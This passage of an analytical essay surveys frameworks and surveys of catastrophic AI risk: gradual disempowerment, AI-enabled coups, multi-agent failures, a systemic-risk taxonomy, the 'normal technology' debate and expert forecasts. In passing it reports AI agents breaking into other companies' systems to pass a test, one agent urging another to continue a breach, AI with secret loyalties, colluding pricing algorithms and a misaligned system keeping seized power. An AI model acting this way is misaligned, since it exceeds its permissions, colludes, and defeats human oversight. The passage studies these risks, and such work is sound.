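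| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so those that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI systems create, select and pass on ideas | Ideas that harm people can keep spreading |
| State | It needs taxes, officials and soldiers | AI generates the revenue and does the work | Elections continue, but the government can ignore the voters |

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Competition could break the link between working and spending. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more dependent on AI. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages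 would not be a reliable sign that all was well.

Their cultural example is Sydney, a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

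States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent for how AI could change government. They depend less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

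No AI system has to go rogue for any of this to happen. A retailer's AI might cut costs, a ministry's AI might process benefit claims, and a broadcaster's AI might hold viewers' attention, all exactly as instructed. Each could pass every safety test while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

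"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Even relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

### Would people let it happen?

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so the three systems might keep one another in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one system can weaken another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would relieve poverty but leave citizens relying for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

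People might also organise to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. He thinks the feedback loops they describe only make the risk worse. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

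This is a serious objection, but the Luddites only partly support it, because their direct impact was short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-enhanced security forces to be able to predict and suppress unrest. But if mass unemployment came before governments had automated their police, protesters would still have a great deal of leverage.

Jedlička gives reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but he also expects the mere anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval, possibly including conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

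He also doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower people everywhere. The EU protects workers more strongly than the United States does, for example, and China's government more tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such differences may not last, because countries that give up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that don't.

The argument assumes that AI will replace people in most roles. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, see total automation as only one way AI could develop, and they want more research on AI that makes human workers more capable. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the assumption for government, arguing in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even human-level AI would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without people.

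People might also keep their influence by owning the machines, although wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power, though to entrepreneurs rather than machines.

Gradual disempowerment is best understood as a slower route to loss of control. Chin treats it this way in a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI to people who cannot afford to survive, but the flowchart covers only the absolute version of disempowerment.

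Gradual disempowerment still deserves a separate entry, because it needs different safeguards from a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, taxing AI revenue, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

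### Seizing power without a weapon

AI could also concentrate power in the hands of a few people. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson and his co-authors examine this danger from AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies are vulnerable.

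Coups are difficult partly because they require many people. Davidson and his co-authors explain in a summary of *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. If a hypothetical plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the plot has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI does the work of 990 of those people, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

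The report identifies three risk factors:

- An AI workforce could be loyal to an institution's leaders personally.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities that are useful in a coup.

Using AI to stage a coup is misuse in the ordinary sense, but many definitions would not cover it. SB 53 would not cover a bloodless coup that people directed throughout. DeepMind's definition covers only users who defy the developer, so it would exclude a plotter who runs the AI company. The EU's code covers the danger only indirectly, for example if the plotters manipulate important decision-makers.

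AI-enabled seizure of power is the strongest candidate for a new category. It could happen without a rogue system or a weapon of mass destruction, and most of the short lists omit its outcome, lasting rule by a small group. Filters on questions about biology would not prevent it. The three risk factors suggest other precautions, such as testing models for hidden loyalties and making sure that nobody has sole access to the most capable ones.

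A coup could also contribute to an AI takeover. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems. A misaligned system might then keep the power for itself.

### When many agents interact

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes what can go wrong among AI agents as a group. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents with competing goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. One case study covers collusion among pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. Two such algorithms could keep prices high without any agreement between their owners if each learned that the other would match any price cut.

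Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely, including unequal access to information, networks that spread the effects of a fault, and selection pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others. The list covers more than the AI race that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which the competitors are mainly companies and states.

Testing agents one at a time can easily miss such failures. Separate tests might not have revealed, for example, that one agent could urge another to continue the Hugging Face breach. But testing combinations soon becomes impractical. A company with 1,000 different agents would need 1,000 tests to check each one alone and 499,500 to check every pair, and larger groups would require even more.

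Interaction between agents is usually a contributing cause of risks already on these lists, because it can make a cyberattack or a loss of control more likely. Adding it matters most for a kind of harm that lists of rogue agents and weapons don't cover, in which every agent behaves acceptably but the group still causes harm. This is roughly what happened in the flash crash of 2010.

### Thirteen systemic risks

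Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) looked for omissions more systematically in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a review of academic work on large-scale risks from AI. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract. They then checked 112 documents thoroughly and kept 86.

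The review identified 13 categories of systemic risk, as the EU defines the term: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. It also listed 50 sources of these risks.

The taxonomy puts rogue AI and loss of control under "control" and CBRN weapons under "warfare". It does not list the other dangers in this table by name, so their placement is based on its descriptions.

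| Danger | Category | Related sources |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI and loss of control | Control | Misaligned objectives, deceptive alignment, power-seeking |
| CBRN weapons | Warfare | Ability to enhance pathogens, terrorist access |
| Gradual disempowerment | Irreversible change, economy, democracy | Ability to replace people, over-reliance on AI |
| Seizure of power by a few people | Power | Surveillance, AI in totalitarian regimes |
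| Failures among many agents | No single category | Connected networks, interactions between AI components |

The taxonomy does not cleanly separate causes from outcomes. Misalignment appears both in the description of "control" and among the 50 sources. "Governance" means that AI is hard to regulate, which is more a reason other harms might occur than a harm in itself.

The number of categories also doesn't show how much each risk matters. Uuk and colleagues list them alphabetically and take no position on which are plausible. They based this first version on a rapid review of the documents and planned a more thorough one. They also excluded blogs and websites, where much of the debate about rogue AI has taken place. They conclude that systemic risks usually build up over time and resemble climate change more than a sudden event. This is similar to Kasirzadeh's view, but she co-wrote the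 taxonomy, so it is not fully independent support.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Some critics would shift attention away from catastrophe. Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate present harms from existential risk, because harms such as surveillance and manipulation are what accumulative risk consists of. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk, made this separation in a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites. He said that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider as "existentially serious".

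In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt technology slowly. Electric power took nearly 40 years to produce clear gains in productivity, since factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

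Slow adoption would also give people time to catch misaligned systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question.

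If AI is a normal technology, they argue, then discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than a rogue superintelligence. They see some resemblance to accumulative risk, but they are concerned with the ordinary pursuit of profit and power, whereas Kasirzadeh's story includes attackers. They also think these harms are unlikely to be existential, so they mainly object to the list's priorities and don't add a new catastrophe to it.

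*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes most of this. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, whatever cautious institutions do. One study it cites found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. It also rejects the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a different kind of risk, and in early 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because it had not yet happened.

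The AI Futures Project is right that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ignore a danger. Events in 2026 also weaken the paperclip argument. OpenAI's agents behaved rather like the robot when they broke into other companies' systems to pass a test, and staff who saw an early alert let the test continue. But the harm was limited, and OpenAI strengthened its controls afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to learn in roughly this way.

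Slow adoption offers less protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a factory before using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks that AI's dangers are unusual because even developers cannot foresee them, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions help for only a few months, until similar models become widely available. They would put more effort into resilience, such as screening DNA orders and securing hospitals and power grids. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want resilience to become central, with alignment as one defence among many.

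The AI Futures Project doubts that such defences would hold against a superintelligent opponent. Hardened infrastructure is no substitute for alignment once AI systems are much more capable than people, just as an intelligence agency needs good computer security but also has to make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy.

The two sides disagree less about the near term. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, agree that AI will work mainly as a normal tool until a strong form of general AI arrives. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated research makes that condition much less remote. Narayanan argues that even then, no milestone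 inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kulveit and colleagues could agree with him, because their scenario requires only that people eventually lose their jobs and influence.

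## How do experts rank the risks?

Disputes about which risks to list depend partly on how likely and severe each one is. In the June 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at about one in five. Forecasters who answered a narrower question about epidemics gave much lower figures.

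### How the survey worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and participants can revise their own. Anonymity makes participants less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements caused only by misreading them.

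The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. About two thirds of those who named their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine people worked at frontier AI companies.

The 24 risks were the subdomains of the MIT database. Experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would give that level 20 points. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global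 collapse of democracy.

Experts ranked the risks twice, under two different scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario assumed no additional measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
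| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misaligned goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The order of the top five risks means little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The 95 percent interval for a weapons or cyber catastrophe is 15.1 to 27.5 percent, compared with 12.1 to 24.8 percent for concentration of power.

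Misaligned goals ranked outside the top five for average severity, although experts thought they were more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. An average can hide a small chance of disaster. If an expert gave 20 points to "catastrophic" and 80 to "negligible", the average would be 1.8, while a risk certain to do "substantial" harm would score 3. One participant, who expected many narrower AI systems to cause smaller failures, said that people who imagine a single superintelligence tend to expect either success or catastrophe. Others doubted that current AI has goals. All the experts answered before the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

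The organisers also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 percent.

### Why did structural risks score so highly?

As a group, the experts rated structural risks about as high as weapons. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they put the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent for environmental harm and 11 percent each for inequality and concentration of power, compared with 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. The published comments include reasons for rating structural risks highly, but no direct comparison with weapons.

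One reason is that structural risks cause other risks. Peter Slattery, who helped run the study, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. After reading other people's comments, one participant concluded that many severe scenarios start with developers cutting corners to keep up, and raised their scores.

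Participants also thought some of these risks would be hard to reverse. The companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it and can use those profits to strengthen their position. One expert pointed out that pragmatic safety measures do nothing about market power and that antitrust cases move slowly. Another left out risks that governance or technical fixes would probably reduce soon, such as data leaks, and chose over-reliance on AI partly because it grows unnoticed. That expert also chose dangerous capabilities, so this reasoning doesn't always favour structural risks.

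The ratings for competition fit the first reason better than the second. With pragmatic mitigations, its rated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for weapons. One participant suggested that developers could ease competition by forming a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another. Experts seem to have seen competition as a serious cause of harm that modest cooperation could reduce.

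### What did the experts count as a catastrophe?

The scale may have raised some estimates because it covered harm over five years, whether or not that harm came from a single incident. One participant wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's pay, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing.

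Neither case resembles a pandemic, and California's single-incident rule would probably exclude both. An 11 percent chance of catastrophe from unemployment and a 12 percent chance from weapons may therefore describe very different amounts of suffering. The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

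Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks above 10 percent as intolerable. This is a fair reason for concern, but engineers in those industries have decades of failure data, while the AI figures are averages of personal judgements. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

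### Forecasts for epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate in their Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent assuming AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The higher figure does not account for how likely AI is to gain those abilities.

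A later survey compared some forecasters' predictions with a real result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of the Active Site laboratory trial.

| | Completed the core tasks with internet only | Completed them with AI as well |
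|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Superforecasters can also underestimate AI progress, since AI has improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

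The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. When they imagined a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success led to roughly double the original estimate, which suggests these forecasters think other things also hold attackers back.

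The estimates vary widely around the medians. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The question also covered laboratory accidents, so the estimates do not isolate the risk of deliberate misuse.

### Older forecasts of extinction

The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October 2022. The table gives the median estimates for extinction by 2100, which the institute published in 2023.

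| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |

Both groups considered AI the greater danger, but the experts' estimate for AI was three times their estimate for pathogens, while the superforecasters' was 38 times theirs. The tournament ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

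### Why can't the probabilities be added up?

The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over five years. An annual epidemic risk of 0.3 percent, if constant, comes to about 1.5 percent over the same period. The Delphi figure is 14 times as high, even though its death threshold is also ten times as high. The two groups of experts may disagree by much less than that, since the Delphi category also includes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and purely financial losses.

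Categories within one survey can overlap too. The Delphi study defines its weapons and cyberattacks category by a person's deliberate use of AI, and its dangerous capabilities category by what the AI can do. It acknowledges that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

Here is an invented example. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them, a weapon causes a catastrophe, and in 15, a misaligned AI does. Eight futures appear in both groups because a misaligned AI persuades people to use a weapon. Adding the categories gives 35 percent, but only 27 of the futures contain a catastrophe. The correct calculation subtracts the overlap:

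chance of either = chance of the first + chance of the second − chance of both

The combined risk would be 35 percent if the two categories never overlapped, and 20 percent if every AI catastrophe also involved a weapon. The total therefore depends on how much the categories overlap, which surveys rarely measure.

Experts in the Delphi study were not asked for the overall probability of a catastrophe. Eighteen of the risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing one under business as usual, so adding the probabilities would give at least 180 percent, which is impossible. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each risk would not work either, because that method assumes the risks are independent, and a race between developers could make several of them more likely at once.

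### Estimating disasters that have never happened

Some researchers build estimates from the steps that lead to a disaster. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts with how AI might help people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. In the paper's model, if AI raised the share of them who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

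A model like this makes its assumptions visible, so a critic can change one and see how much the result changes. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians, though with high uncertainty. Their agreement is some evidence that the assumptions are reasonable, but they could see the report's reasoning, and there has been no AI-assisted epidemic to check the result against.

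Such a model also covers only disasters that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation*, a late 2025 proposal by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, tries to address this by combining written scenarios with insurance underwriting. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process to produce rough estimates for more disasters that nobody had previously imagined.

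The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radiological car bomb in Atlanta, giving them the date, street corner and wind direction. From these details, insurers can work out which buildings they insure would be affected, even though no such attack has happened.

A simple insurance model adds up the losses from every event in a period:

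total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of events, which is random, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a kind of disaster happened once every 50 years on average and cost $300 billion each time (both figures are invented), the expected loss would be $6 billion a year. Estimating the losses is harder than this arithmetic because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, nobody can do it without some idea of what could go wrong.

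Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, which seems wise because vivid stories often feel more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story less probable, so a power failure that starts in Ohio on a Tuesday is less likely than a power failure anywhere on any day. Carpenter and colleagues also think detailed scenarios could calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers, since an underwriter may find that a frightening story depends on several unlikely steps.

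Their mathematical model suggests that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, this process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. The model describes an idealised process, so it doesn't show that real underwriters can price an AI catastrophe accurately. Car insurers find out within a year whether their estimates were too low, but underwriters could be wrong by a factor of ten about a disaster that might happen once in a century, and decades could pass before anyone noticed.
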